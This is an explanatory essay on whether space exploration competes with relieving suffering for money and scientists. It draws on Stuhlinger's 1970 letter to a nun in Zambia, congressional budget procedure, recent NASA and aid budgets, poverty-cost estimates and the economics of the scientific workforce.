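# Reducing suffering or exploring space: do the two compete for scientific resources?

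## The dispute and the claims it rests on

Space exploration and the relief of suffering both need scientists, engineers and a great deal of money, mostly public. Since the early 1960s, when the United States set out to land people on the Moon, critics have argued that some of the resources used for space should go to helping people who are hungry, sick or poorly educated. Defenders of space programmes usually answer that the two aims do not compete, or that exploration eventually helps the poor as well. The dispute began with the Cold War space race and has continued since, with critics now objecting to billionaires' rockets as well as NASA's in nearly the same words.

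One exchange of letters contains most of the argument. In 1970 Sister Mary Jucunda, a nun based in Zambia, wrote to Ernst Stuhlinger, the associate director for science at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, who was studying a crewed voyage to Mars. She asked how he could suggest spending billions of dollars on the voyage while many children on Earth were starving to death. Stuhlinger replied on 6 May with a long, courteous letter, *Why Explore Space?* (1970), and a photograph of the Earth taken from lunar orbit. NASA later published the letter, and the National Space Club distributed a reprint titled *Why Space?* (1970).

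He did not plead ignorance. He had known about famine, he wrote, long before he knew that a flight to Mars was feasible, and he still thought the flight worth making. His reasons come down to four claims, which have little to do with one another:

1. Money cut from the space budget would not reach the hungry.
2. Space programmes draw young people into science.
3. Space technology, satellites above all, helps people on Earth.
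4. Research can relieve more suffering than relief itself.

### Stuhlinger's four claims

The federal budget was then about $200 billion a year, and 1.6 percent of it went to space. An average taxpayer with an income of $10,000 paid about $30 of tax towards the space programme. Stuhlinger explained that one, three or five of those dollars could not be sent to hungry children instead, because Congress approves each agency's budget line by line and NASA's can contain only items related to aeronautics and space. If Congress struck out an item, the government would not collect the money unless another department already had approval for an increase that would absorb it. Food for children abroad needed its own budget line. Stuhlinger said he would support one with "an emphatic yes" and would gladly pay higher taxes for it. This argument concerns congressional procedure, so Sister Mary could have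 accepted all of it and still thought that the country had its priorities wrong.

He wrote less about recruitment. He argued that tackling hunger, disease and pollution requires more basic knowledge, and therefore more young people who choose science as a career. He thought the space programme was an almost ideal way to give them the challenging problems and steady funding they need, but he offered no figures. Critics had already objected in 1963 that the programme attracted young people, because a physicist who works on rockets is unavailable for other work.

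His case for the practical benefits is the longest part of the letter. Satellites can survey crops, soil, drought and snow cover over wide areas and radio the results to the ground, and he cited an estimate that even a modest system would add many billions of dollars' worth of food a year. He admitted that getting food to the people who need it was a separate problem, because small countries fear the influence that comes with a large country's grain. He hoped better relations between states would help. As an example, he cited the Apollo 13 accident a few weeks earlier, when the Soviet Union stopped its radio transmissions on Apollo's frequencies and stationed ships in case the crew needed rescue. He added that about a thousand space innovations a year went into ordinary products, from sewing machines to medical instruments.

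Stuhlinger himself raised the obvious objection that anyone who wants a better heart monitor should build a heart monitor. He answered that a very hard goal stimulates the imagination and prompts other work, so engineers pursuing one often make progress where a direct attempt would have stalled. He expected the spin-offs of a Mars voyage alone to repay its cost many times over, but this forecast is untested because nobody has yet made the voyage.

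To argue that research can do more than relief, Stuhlinger told a story he called only "supposedly true". About 400 years ago, a German count gave much of his income to the poor of his town. He met a man who spent his evenings grinding small lenses and looking at tiny creatures through them, and took him into his castle to do this full time. The townspeople, who were suffering from plague, were furious at what they saw as waste, but the count kept giving to them and paying the lens-grinder. This work, and similar work elsewhere, led to the microscope, which Stuhlinger thought had done more for medicine than any other invention. He concluded that the count did more against suffering by keeping some money for research than he could have by giving it all away.

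The story is weak evidence. It may be a legend, and Stuhlinger chose it knowing how it ended, whereas the townspeople could not tell this lens-grinder from other hobbyists whose work came to nothing. He also granted that other people were doing similar work, so the microscope might well have been invented without the count. And a lens that shows microbes is much closer to medicine than a rocket to Mars is. Still, someone who cares only about the sick can have good reason to pay for work that doesn't appear to help them.

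The story is also hard to reconcile with the point about Congress. The count has one purse, and he could have fed a hungry family with the money he gives the lens-grinder. Stuhlinger went on to explain that the American government does not work like that. If space money could never have fed anyone, there is no food aid to weigh the research against.

### Objections from 1962 to 2026

Stuhlinger was answering a complaint that was already eight years old. In 1962 Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin proposed a Space Manpower Commission to study how the lunar programme was affecting the country's supply of scientists. The Senate rejected the proposal by 83 votes to 12, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site.

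Opposition was much broader a year later. In March 1963 James Webb, NASA's administrator, asked Congress for $5.712 billion, 54 percent more than a year earlier. Estimates of Apollo's final cost then ran from $20 billion to $40 billion. Many of the scientists who objected were concerned more about research than about the poor. Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, reports their complaints that Apollo had almost no scientific value and lured promising young people away from other research. One astronomer called the programme "an engineering binge". Philip Abelson, the editor of the journal *Science*, wrote that unmanned probes could return more and better data for about one percent of the money.

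Critics also complained that social needs were going unmet, and Warren Weaver of the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation made this complaint most concretely. In a written statement to the Senate space committee, he listed what $30 billion could buy, a sum he called "undoubtedly an underestimate" of Apollo's final cost. It would pay for a 10 percent rise for every American teacher for ten years, $10 million for each of 200 small colleges, scholarships to produce 50,000 new doctorates in science and engineering, ten new medical schools, complete universities for 53 poor countries and three more Rockefeller Foundations. He proposed to spend the remaining $100 million on telling the public about science. Much of the list was for universities, and none of it was for food. The ten scientists who testified in person over two days in June did not agree that space was distorting American science. Defenders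 of Apollo also made the political argument that schools and welfare would have to win votes on their own merits, and that nobody had promised them Apollo's $3 billion a year if it were cancelled. Stuhlinger made the same argument seven years later when he explained the budget process.

NASA's *Astronautics and Aeronautics, 1963* (1964) records that Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas told the Senate on 17 October 1963 that there was "a dangerous imbalance" between spending on arms and space and spending on jobs and education. He wanted Congress to cut NASA's money substantially and give the savings to education and employment programmes then before it. He questioned whether the Moon project was urgent enough to justify putting off other national efforts indefinitely, though he did not ask the country to give it up. *Fulbright Urges Space Fund Cut*, a press report of the speech, notes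 a weakness in the plan, that nobody could be sure the savings would go where he wanted. Fulbright cited scientists who thought an unmanned flight could gather as much information at a tenth of the cost. Abelson had said a hundredth, and the gap between the two figures suggests how rough they were.

The following June, Fulbright moved to cut Apollo's funding by 10 percent, or $267.75 million, and lost by 38 votes to 42 (Voteview, *88th Congress > Senate > Vote 414*, 1964). That same year, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni published a book arguing against the Moon programme.

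The protest that people remember took place in July 1969, on the eve of the Apollo 11 launch. Ralph Abernathy, who had succeeded Martin Luther King as president of the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, led a march of poor families and several mules to the edge of the Kennedy Space Center, where NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, met them. According to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*, Abernathy told Paine that a fifth of the nation lacked adequate food, clothing, shelter and medical care, and called space flight an inhuman priority. PBS reports that he deplored the "tragic and inexcusable gulf" between the country's technical abilities and its social injustice. Paine answered that if not pushing the launch button would solve the problems of poverty, "then we would not push that button".

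Abernathy's requests were more modest than his language. He wanted places at the launch for some of the families, NASA's support for the fight against poverty, and its technical staff's help in tackling hunger. Paine agreed to all of it, according to his own memo, quoted in *Hundreds Demonstrated Against Poverty at Apollo 11 Moon Launch*. But he warned that NASA's advances were "child's play" beside the human problems Abernathy faced. Hosea Williams, another marcher, said, "We do not oppose the Moon shot," in a statement reprinted by The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. The marchers were protesting against the way the country chose its priorities. Fifty years later, in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *Civil Rights Activists Protest Apollo 11* (2019), the space historian Roger Launius called their question very valid and said NASA had never had much success in answering it.

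By 2021 the rockets in the news belonged to private companies, and the emphasis had moved from money towards talent. The day after Jeff Bezos's company Blue Origin carried the actor William Shatner to the edge of space, the BBC broadcast an interview with Prince William. BBC's *Prince William* reports that he wanted some of "the world's greatest brains and minds" to work on repairing the Earth, not on finding somewhere else to live. AP's *Prince William* presented the remark as criticism of how very rich men use their wealth, though his words are about where clever people work. He was promoting the Earthshot Prize, an environmental award named after and inspired by Kennedy's moonshot, so Apollo still served as a model for achieving something difficult. A reader's letter in Santa Barbara Independent's *Catastrophic Priorities* (2026) likewise argues that people clever enough to settle the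 Moon should apply their intelligence to protecting the Earth.

The more developed criticism of 2026 leaves room for space exploration. Samanth Subramanian, in The New Republic's *The Tragedy of the New Space Race*, writes that tech magnates such as Bezos and Elon Musk "could have improved health care or paid off student debt" but went after new worlds to master instead. Stuhlinger's account of congressional budgets doesn't answer this criticism, because billionaires can spend their money on something else without a committee's permission. Yet Subramanian thinks it essential that people explore the universe, and ends by asking for different space programmes under different management. The philosopher Ben Bramble wants new space activity to be purely scientific for now and run jointly by governments, according to Foust's (2026) review of his book *Lunacy*. Foust objects that this rule would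 probably exclude communications and navigation satellites, which modern societies depend on. Neither Subramanian nor Bramble asks that the money go to the children first, as Sister Mary seemed to want.

### The reply that the choice is false

Defenders of the new companies tend to reject the question. Christopher Mason, a professor of genomics at Weill Cornell Medicine, has worked on dozens of missions with NASA, SpaceX and others. After a private crew made the first commercial spacewalk in September 2024, he wrote that insisting on tackling poverty and disease before space is "a false dichotomy" and that progress "is not a zero-sum game". The United States reached the Moon in the 1960s while its economy grew substantially, and NASA's share of the federal budget has since fallen from a peak of 4.4 percent to 0.47 percent. Mason quotes Jared Isaacman, who paid for and commanded the 2024 flight,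 as saying that people can explore the cosmos and build children's hospitals too, and that those who see a "binary choice" are shortsighted.

Abernathy and Fulbright objected to the proportion of money spent on space. Neither denied that a rich country can pay for both rockets and hospitals, as the United States did in the 1960s, but a government that funds both still decides how much each receives. NASA's shrinking share of the budget affects how much money is in dispute, but not what that money would buy elsewhere.

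### Terms

The **opportunity cost** of spending money or time is the value of its best alternative use. Weaver tried to state Apollo's opportunity cost with his list of colleges and medical schools. If Stuhlinger was right about Congress, the true alternative was whatever taxpayers would have bought with the $30 they kept.

A situation is **zero-sum** if whatever one goal gains, the other loses. NASA's budget for a single year comes close. In late 1962 the head of its crewed flight office proposed moving money to Apollo from the agency's other programmes. Webb refused, but each dollar moved would have left a dollar less for work such as space science. Mason conflates this idea with opportunity cost. In a growing economy both budgets can rise, so the situation need not be zero-sum, but spending a dollar on one goal still has an opportunity cost, because that dollar can't be spent on the other.

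Reasoning **at the margin** means considering the effect of the next dollar or person rather than the average so far. In October 1963 senators asked NASA's leaders how much the crewed landing would add to the cost of the rest of space exploration. The public figure for the whole effort was $20 billion. Webb put the extra cost of the landing at less than $3 billion, Robert Seamans, the agency's associate administrator, said $2 billion, and George Mueller, who ran crewed flight, said $1 billion. All three had an interest in a low number, and their estimates did not cover quite the same things. Even so, $20 billion was the wrong figure for what cancelling the landing would have freed.

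Programmes also differ in how easily anyone can tell whether they have worked. A **targeted** or narrow programme has one measurable aim, such as preventing child deaths from malaria. An **exploratory** or broad programme is a large one whose benefits are wide, delayed and hard to predict, such as a voyage to Mars. Space programmes can be targeted, as with a satellite that measures drought. Efforts to relieve suffering can be very broad, as with the philosopher David Pearce's proposal to use biological research to abolish suffering altogether.

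### Three questions in one slogan

"Feed the children before you go to Mars" sounds like a single demand. People who say it, and people who reject it, may be answering any of these:

1. Do the two goals compete for money?
2. Do they compete for people?
3. Which does more good with the next dollar, or the next scientist?

Whether reducing suffering and exploring space compete for money depends on who holds the money and under what rules. Fulbright assumed that Congress could move money from one to the other, and Stuhlinger denied that it would. Subramanian was thinking of private fortunes, and neither Fulbright's nor Stuhlinger's reasoning applies to those.

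Space exploration and work to reduce suffering could compete for people even if their budgets were entirely separate. Proxmire worried about this in 1962, and so did Prince William in 2021. Whether they do compete depends partly on whether a rocket engineer could help fight hunger, and would want to. Abernathy evidently thought NASA's engineers could help, but Paine's remark about child's play suggests that he had doubts. Stuhlinger's point about recruitment complicates the question, because if space draws people into science who would otherwise have gone into law or banking, the number of scientists is not fixed.

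Even if money and people never moved between the two, people would still have to ask which does more good. A legislator has to decide where to spend a new dollar, and a student has to choose a career. Comparing the options requires a common measure, and the parties have never agreed on one. Weaver counted medical schools and doctorates, while Stuhlinger counted harvests and inventions. Bill Gates, who has said he would rather pay for measles vaccines than for a trip to Mars, counts lives. Mason considers the survival of all known life after the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, and almost any present cost looks small by comparison.

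## Whether money not spent on space reaches the poor

The US government spent about $6.8 trillion in 2024, including roughly $25 billion on NASA. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, NASA's share was 0.36 percent, according to The Planetary Society, a group that campaigns for space exploration. Stuhlinger told Sister Mary that a dollar cut from NASA's budget would not reach a hungry child. Whether he was right depends on who makes the cut and when in the year they make it.

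### How a NASA dollar could become a health dollar

NASA spends about a year negotiating its budget request, first internally and then with the White House budget office. That office also negotiates with every other agency, so the president can ask for a billion dollars less for NASA and a billion more for, say, malaria control, but Congress doesn't have to agree. For fiscal 2026 NASA requested a billion dollars for a rapid programme to send people to Mars, and The Planetary Society's *The consensus problem* reports that Congress never acknowledged the request in its final legislation.

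Congress next sets the totals. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 requires the House and Senate to agree on overall spending each year and set a ceiling for each committee that controls some of it. The Appropriations Committee in each chamber then divides its ceiling among its subcommittees, as the Congressional Research Service's *Enforceable Spending Allocations in the Congressional Budget Process* (2025) explains. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) lists twelve subcommittees. One handles commerce, justice and science, including NASA, while another handles health and a third handles foreign aid.

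At this step a cut to NASA could most easily become money for health or aid. The committee can lower one ceiling and raise another by the same amount without changing the total. Few people notice, partly because the full House and Senate never vote on the split, according to the Biophysical Society's *What are appropriations?* Aherne (2023) notes in an earlier edition of the Research Service's guide that the committees may also revise the split afterwards.

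Once the ceilings are in place, NASA competes for money with the other agencies in the same bill. The Senate's draft for fiscal 2027 contains $81.06 billion. The *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists law enforcement, scientific research and space exploration among the "competing priorities" the committee is balancing. NASA would get $24.9 billion, the FBI $11.5 billion and the agency that runs the weather service $6.2 billion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*. A senator who takes a billion dollars from NASA at this stage can give it to the FBI. If she tries to add it to the foreign aid bill, and that bill has already reached its ceiling, any colleague can raise a formal objection. The transfer can still go through if nobody objects or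 Congress waives the rule. The rule doesn't apply in years when Congress sets only informal ceilings.

The finished bill ties each sum to a purpose. In the Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, for example, the International Trade Administration gets $590 million for trade work and must spend at least $16.4 million of it enforcing certain duties against China. NASA's money is restricted in the same way, so after the president signs the bill, NASA's administrator can't send it to a clinic. If Congress later cancels an item, the main effect is that the Treasury borrows less.

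Much of what the government does for poor people lies outside this process. More than 70 percent of federal spending needs no annual vote. That includes Medicaid, which pays for poor Americans' health care, and food stamps, and cutting NASA's budget would not increase spending on either. Congress can also exempt spending from the ceilings by labelling it an emergency, so it could pay for famine relief abroad without cutting other programmes.

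Congress often doesn't shift money between programs because it is late in passing its spending bills. On 30 November 2026, it had not completed the twelve bills for fiscal 2027, and a temporary law was keeping agencies open until 11 December. Trapnell (2026), in *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, thought another temporary law was the most likely outcome. These laws generally keep agencies' funding at existing levels.

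Stuhlinger was right that cutting an item from NASA's budget does not by itself pay for anything else, and he was writing four years before the 1974 act set up the system of ceilings. But he was describing a single vote. Over several years, a government that limits its total spending has to take from some programmes to add to others. In 1968 Congress gave President Johnson an income-tax surcharge, largely to pay for the Vietnam War, on condition that he cut $6 billion of spending, and NASA's spending fell by $470 million the following year. Such a limit makes NASA compete with everything else the government does, but it doesn't determine who gets the money NASA loses, and hungry children abroad have no vote in that decision.

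### What happened when NASA shrank

NASA's budget cuts after 1966 offer a rough test. Its spending fell from $5.93 billion in 1966 to $3.75 billion in 1970, according to OpenTheBooks, a group that publishes government accounts. Its share of the federal budget fell from 4.4 percent to about 1 percent by 1975. If the money cut from NASA went to the world's poor, foreign aid should have risen.

When NASA's spending fell in the late 1960s, foreign aid fell too. The budget's *Historical Tables* have a line called "Funds Appropriated to the President", which consisted largely of foreign aid, some of it military. It dropped from 2.5 percent of federal spending in 1966 to 1.4 percent in 1970, or from about $3.4 billion to $2.8 billion before allowing for inflation. The earlier years don't suggest a direct rivalry either. Between 1962 and 1965 NASA's spending quadrupled, while the same line held steady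 at about 3 percent of a growing budget.

Poor people in the United States did much better. Medicaid and Medicare, the health programme for older people, both date from 1965 and grew fast. Food stamps went to about 3 million people in 1969 and about 17 million in 1975. By then they cost more than NASA. Someone who agreed with Abernathy could say the country had reordered its priorities much as he asked.

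NASA's decline did not necessarily pay for any of this. Congress created Medicare and Medicaid when NASA's budget was close to its peak, so it evidently didn't need to cancel Apollo first. Defence spending rose by more than $20 billion between 1966 and 1968, many times what NASA lost, and the cost of the war may have reduced spending on both space and foreign aid. Nobody knows what Congress would have done if NASA had kept its 4.4 percent, and aid might have fallen further. The figures do rule out the simplest version of the critics' hope, that money cut from the space programme would go to foreign aid.

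### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

For fiscal 2026 the White House asked for $18.8 billion for NASA, about a quarter less than the year before. No administration had proposed so large a one-year cut, according to a *Chart* by Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's chief of space policy. Medical research was to lose even more. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) compares the request with the previous year's estimates:

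| Research and development at | Proposed change | Proposed total |
|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | −41% | $27.0 billion |
| NASA | −34% | $7.2 billion |
| National Science Foundation | −55% | $3.1 billion |
| Department of Defense | +23% | $112.9 billion |

Defence gained only because the White House counted $37.1 billion from a separate law. Without that money, military research would have shrunk as well.

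Foreign aid was already shrinking. During 2025 the administration cancelled most programmes at USAID, the main American aid agency, and closed the agency in July. That month Congress also withdrew about $9 billion it had previously approved, roughly $8 billion of it for aid. Malaria programmes and space telescopes therefore faced cuts from the same government in the same year, and neither stood to gain from cuts to the other.

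Congress refused most of the research cuts. It gave NASA $24.4 billion, $400 million less than in fiscal 2025, and gave the National Institutes of Health $458 million more. The Research Service's account does not link these two changes, although they are similar in size. They came through different subcommittees, and the National Science Foundation also lost $310 million. The service warns that cancelled grants, frozen funds and staff cuts may affect how agencies use the money Congress has approved.

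NASA's final figure was 30 percent above the request. According to The Planetary Society, Congress had never before raised a NASA request by more than 9 percent, except after the Challenger disaster. Congress may have added the money partly because NASA spends nearly three-quarters of its budget on contracts with almost 5,000 American businesses, universities and other organisations, and supports jobs in every state. Foreign recipients of aid, such as a clinic in Zambia, have no member of Congress to represent them.

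The White House again requested $18.8 billion for NASA for fiscal 2027. Smith (2026) reports in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* that the House Appropriations Committee proposed $24.4 billion in May and the Senate subcommittee proposed $24.874 billion in November. The two proposals differ more on NASA's science programmes, which would get $7.43 billion under the Senate version and $6 billion under the House version. The House version would cut science by $1.3 billion from 2026 but leave NASA's total almost unchanged, so the money taken from science would go to other parts of NASA.

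### NASA's budget and the cost of ending extreme poverty

Some defenders of NASA reply that its budget is too small to matter to the poor. Space Daily's *NASA's whole 2026 budget was 24 billion dollars* (2026) compares that budget with the estimated cost of ending extreme poverty, $318 billion a year, and concludes that redirecting NASA's entire budget would cover about a thirteenth of the cost.

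The estimate comes from economists who asked how cheaply governments could bring extreme poverty down to 1 percent of the population by giving people cash. If a government knew how far each household fell below the poverty line, it could give each one that amount. Doing this everywhere would cost about 0.08 percent of the world's annual output. But no government has this information. Household surveys in poor countries typically reach between one person in 10,000 and one in 100,000. The economists used these surveys to learn which visible characteristics, such as the materials a house is made of, are associated with poverty, and then worked out the cheapest way to reach the 1 percent target using only those characteristics. Some of the money inevitably goes to people who need less of it, or none.

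In their working paper of December 2025, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2025), in *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, put the cost at $170 billion a year for 23 countries. Stanford Graduate School of Business gives the worldwide figure as roughly $318 billion, and Space Daily adds that this covers 85 countries and 533 million people. A revision, also called *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026), appeared in September and draws on more surveys:

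| | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with survey data | 23 | 34 |
| Their share of the world's extreme poor | 50% | 76% |
| Yearly cost in those countries | $170 billion | $211 billion |
| Yearly cost worldwide | about $318 billion | $304 billion |

All four costs use the older poverty line of $2.15 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. The World Bank has since raised the line to $3.00. Using the higher line increases the cost by 50 percent in Sahoo and colleagues' (2025) conference slides and by 64 percent in the September revision. If the 64 percent increase held worldwide, the total would be about $500 billion a year, and NASA's budget would cover a twentieth of it.

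All this is a fair answer to the claim that NASA's spending prevents the world from ending poverty, but not to the claim that the money would do more good elsewhere. Dividing $318 billion by 533 million people gives an average cost of about $600 a person a year, so $24.4 billion would cover some 40 million people. This estimate is rough, because costs vary between countries and delivering the cash also costs money. Space Daily's reasoning is flawed because spending can help many people without ending poverty, just as a hospital is worth building even though it can't end disease.

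A critic of space spending need not want to redirect NASA's whole budget. Fulbright asked for a tenth of Apollo's. The useful comparison is between what a smaller sum, such as a billion dollars, would achieve in space and what it would achieve for the poor. A billion dollars is enough to be useful, and GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, says it could deliver "billions more each year". Some health programmes could do more good than cash with the same money.

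The estimates do help NASA's defenders in one respect. Ending extreme poverty would take about 0.3 percent of world output, and governments already give 0.21 percent in official aid, according to the slides. That aid can't simply be subtracted from the cost, because the September revision assumes new money rather than money taken from programmes that already raise living standards. But rich countries could find a sum of that size without cutting their space budgets, so it is hard to blame NASA for their failure to do so.

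### Private fortunes

The rules about subcommittees don't apply to billionaires. Jeff Bezos said in 2017 that he was selling about $1 billion of Amazon shares a year to pay for Blue Origin. He could have given that money to GiveDirectly without anyone's approval, so the opportunity cost is as clear as it was for the count in Stuhlinger's story.

Elon Musk's case is more complicated, because most of his wealth consists of shares in companies he runs. One of them, SpaceX, went on the stock exchange in 2026. Tomaswick (2026) noted in July, in *How the American Public Really Feels About the Booming Space Economy*, that it had not yet listed when pollsters asked voters about it in May. Headlines about a listing tend to confuse the company's money with the founder's. If the company sells new shares, it receives the proceeds, and its directors are supposed to spend them on the business. A founder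 can give away the proceeds from selling his own shares. If he sells none, he may look far richer after the listing but have no more cash.

Newspapers calculate a person's fortune by multiplying the number of shares they own by the latest price, which reflects trades in only a small part of the company. Founders usually cannot sell for some months after a listing. If a founder then tried to sell everything at once, the price would fall, he would owe a great deal of tax, and he would lose control of the company. So a fortune of $100 billion on paper would not buy $100 billion worth of food.

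It would still buy a lot. Musk sold about $16 billion of shares in Tesla, his car company, in late 2021, and more the next year to buy Twitter. In October 2021 David Beasley, the head of the UN's World Food Programme, asked billionaires for $6 billion. Musk replied that he would sell Tesla shares at once if the agency could show how this would solve world hunger. The agency published a plan to spend $6.6 billion keeping 42 million people from famine for a year. The plan would not have solved world hunger, but Musk made Space Daily's mistake by setting that test. He did give away about $5.7 billion of Tesla shares that November, but to his own foundation.

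This kind of giving need not take anything away from space exploration. If Musk sells SpaceX shares to another investor and gives the money to a famine appeal, SpaceX keeps its factories and engineers, and the investor has less to put into something else. The two goals compete only for money that the owner would otherwise have put into rockets, such as the billion dollars Bezos spends on them each year.

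### What voters think NASA costs, and what they want from it

Public opinion limits what Congress can do with NASA's budget, and much of that opinion is based on wrong estimates of its size. In a 2007 survey, the average American thought NASA received about a quarter of the federal budget, according to The Register's *Americans clueless on NASA budgets* (2007). The true share was about 0.6 percent. In a later survey, reported in Business Insider's *Most Americans don't know NASA's share of the federal budget*, the average guess was 6.4 percent, even after the outlet excluded the most extreme answers. The true share was 0.5 percent.

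Americans overestimate foreign aid just as badly. In decades of surveys gathered by Goldberg and Woodworth (2026) in *Budgetary Illusions*, they typically put it at 20 to 25 percent of the budget, when it is 1 percent or less. They said it should be about 10 percent, which is at least ten times the actual share. Someone who believed both the 2007 estimate for NASA and the typical estimate for aid would have thought the two together took nearly half the budget.

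Some of this overestimate comes from the way people answer such questions, since they tend to guess too high for small programmes. When respondents to a 2013 survey had to divide up the whole budget, they gave foreign aid 7 percent, still far too much. The share of people who say the country spends too much on aid often falls by 20 to 40 percentage points after they hear the real figure. But in 2025, 62 percent of the Republicans who had given that answer kept it after hearing the figure, compared with 34 percent of the Democrats who had.

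Support for NASA in polls depends heavily on the question asked. In April, Ipsos (2026) found that 62 percent thought the benefits of sending people into space were worth the costs. In a Marquette Law School poll reported in Mahoning Matters' *What government programs should be slashed?*, 63 percent were willing to cut NASA to reduce the deficit. Global Strategy Group's *The Next Frontier* (2026), a May survey of 1,000 voters, found that 66 percent favoured government funding for space exploration. Only 22 percent said the country spent too much on space, and 18 percent said too little.

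Yet 58 percent of the same voters chose the statement that the country should solve problems on Earth "before investing heavily in space" over the statement that investing in space can help solve problems on Earth. Plenty of people presumably believe both, so the result is weaker than it looks. And none of these questions offered a named programme for the poor in exchange for a smaller NASA, the choice Sister Mary had in mind.

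The polls agree more on what NASA should do. In the Ipsos survey, 70 percent called monitoring the climate, weather and natural disasters very or extremely important, and 23 percent said the same of landing astronauts on Mars. NASA pays for its Earth-observing satellites out of its science budget. The White House wants to cut that budget to $3.9 billion in fiscal 2027, little more than half its present size.

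## Whether scientists and engineers can be moved between the two

To turn Prince William's complaint about the world's best minds into an argument that space exploration costs the poor something, a critic needs three premises:

1. Talented scientists and engineers are scarce, so anyone working on space is missing from other work.
2. Their skills transfer, so they could do useful work against poverty or disease.
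3. A shortage of such people is holding that work back.

If any of these is false, moving the people would not help much. Economists have studied scarcity and changes of field quite closely, though seldom in the space sector. The evidence on what relief work lacks comes mostly from individual cases.

### How scarce they are

As Apollo grew, NASA's staff rose from 10,200 in 1960 to 34,300 in 1965, according to *Moonshot*, an economic study of the space race (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). The number of people working for NASA outside the agency rose from 30,500 to 376,700 over the same period. Of the total workforce of about 411,000 in 1965, 90 percent worked for private contractors and fewer than 2 percent for universities.

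The 400,000 people who worked on Apollo included machinists, clerks and the seamstresses who sewed the spacesuits, so the number of scientists and engineers was much smaller. But the workforce grew tenfold in five years, faster than universities can train people. A first degree takes four years and a doctorate another four to eight, so most of Apollo's experienced engineers must have come from other jobs.

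In *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?* (2001), the economist Paul Romer explains how a rapid rise in research spending affects pay. If salaries are the only cost of research, total spending equals the number of researchers multiplied by their average pay. Suppose a country has 100,000 engineers earning $100,000 each, and the government raises total spending from $10 billion to $11 billion. If the number of engineers stays the same, their pay rises to $110,000 and the country gets no more research than before.

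In this example, the supply curve for engineers is vertical because higher pay produces no new engineers. The extra spending shifts the demand curve to the right, which raises wages but leaves the number of engineers unchanged. Any single employer can still hire more engineers by outbidding the others. NASA was able to fill its positions in the 1960s, but in the short run it did so largely by taking people from other employers.

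Austan Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, looked for this effect in a large government survey of American workers' pay from 1968 to 1994. During the military build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending rose by 11 percent relative to the economy. He estimated, as Romer reports, that this raised physicists' pay by 6.2 percent and aeronautical engineers' pay by 5 percent. If every researcher had received the physicists' rise, a wage bill 11 percent larger would have bought less than 5 percent more work. Goolsbee concluded that conventional estimates of how well research policy works may be 30 to 50 percent too high.

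Higher pay also affects employers who get no government money. Goolsbee gave the example of a computer manufacturer that has to match what defence contractors pay electrical engineers, and so can afford less research of its own. A firm that makes cheap medical devices would be in the same position, so a space programme could set back work on disease without taking any money from a health budget.

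The rises were uneven, though. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that they went to aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, but not to civil, chemical, mining or industrial engineers. Civil engineers design water supplies and sewers, and chemical engineers help to make drugs and fertiliser, so the specialists poor countries might most want were not the ones being bid away. Goolsbee's results also reflect spending on missiles more than on Moon rockets, because his data begin when NASA's budget was already falling. They support the claim that research talent is scarce in the short run, but the scarcity seems to be worst in the specialties closest to aerospace.

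### Whether the supply grows

Over a decade or two, higher pay and more grants should draw more people into science. Romer doubted that American universities would let this happen. The share of the labour force working as research scientists and engineers rose from about 0.3 percent in 1950 to 0.8 percent in the late 1960s, then showed no strong trend for decades. Among white students, 9 percent arrived at university planning to study engineering, but only 5 percent of graduates had studied it. Romer thought universities had little reason to enlarge their science departments when demand rose, because doing so would upset the balance between faculties. Science students also faced harsher grading. At selective universities, 54 percent of the grades in the mathematics courses he compared were As or Bs, against 85 percent in English.

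Students could hardly respond to salaries they didn't know about. Romer had an assistant ask 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none disclosed the range of salaries its graduates earned, though most of the business schools he asked did.

Foreign students did respond. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of doctorates American universities awarded each year in natural sciences and engineering rose from about 12,500 to 19,000. The number going to US citizens rose from 8,000 to 10,000, while the number going to non-citizens doubled to 9,000. Immigration can therefore relieve an American shortage. For someone who cares about poor people worldwide, however, an engineer who moves from Lagos to Houston does not add to the supply of engineers, though the doctorate may provide extra training.

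More recent work gives more support to Stuhlinger's claim that public programmes enlarge the supply of scientists and engineers. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) examines what happened after Congress made large changes to the research budgets of five federal agencies. After an increase outside defence, the number of people earning doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics rose, as did the number of working researchers. NASA received the largest share of the extra money, followed by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

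The response is slow because the extra spending takes about six years to peak and students still have to finish their degrees. It is also a response to civilian research money in general, so a critic of Apollo could accept the finding and argue that the same money spent on medical research would have produced scientists too, trained in medicine. Warren Weaver's list of alternatives to Apollo included scholarships for 50,000 new doctorates, which would have enlarged the supply of scientists without a space program.

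Medical research has since had the opposite problem. Congress doubled the NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003, then let growth stall. Freeman and Van Reenen's *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* found that the surge and slowdown caused serious problems in the job market for researchers and did not fix the poor career prospects that probably deter young people from science. In Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants*, an interviewee says universities responded to each increase by adding more buildings, students and doctorates than the money could support. Grant applicants had a 60 percent chance of success in the 1950s and a 10 percent chance in 2025.

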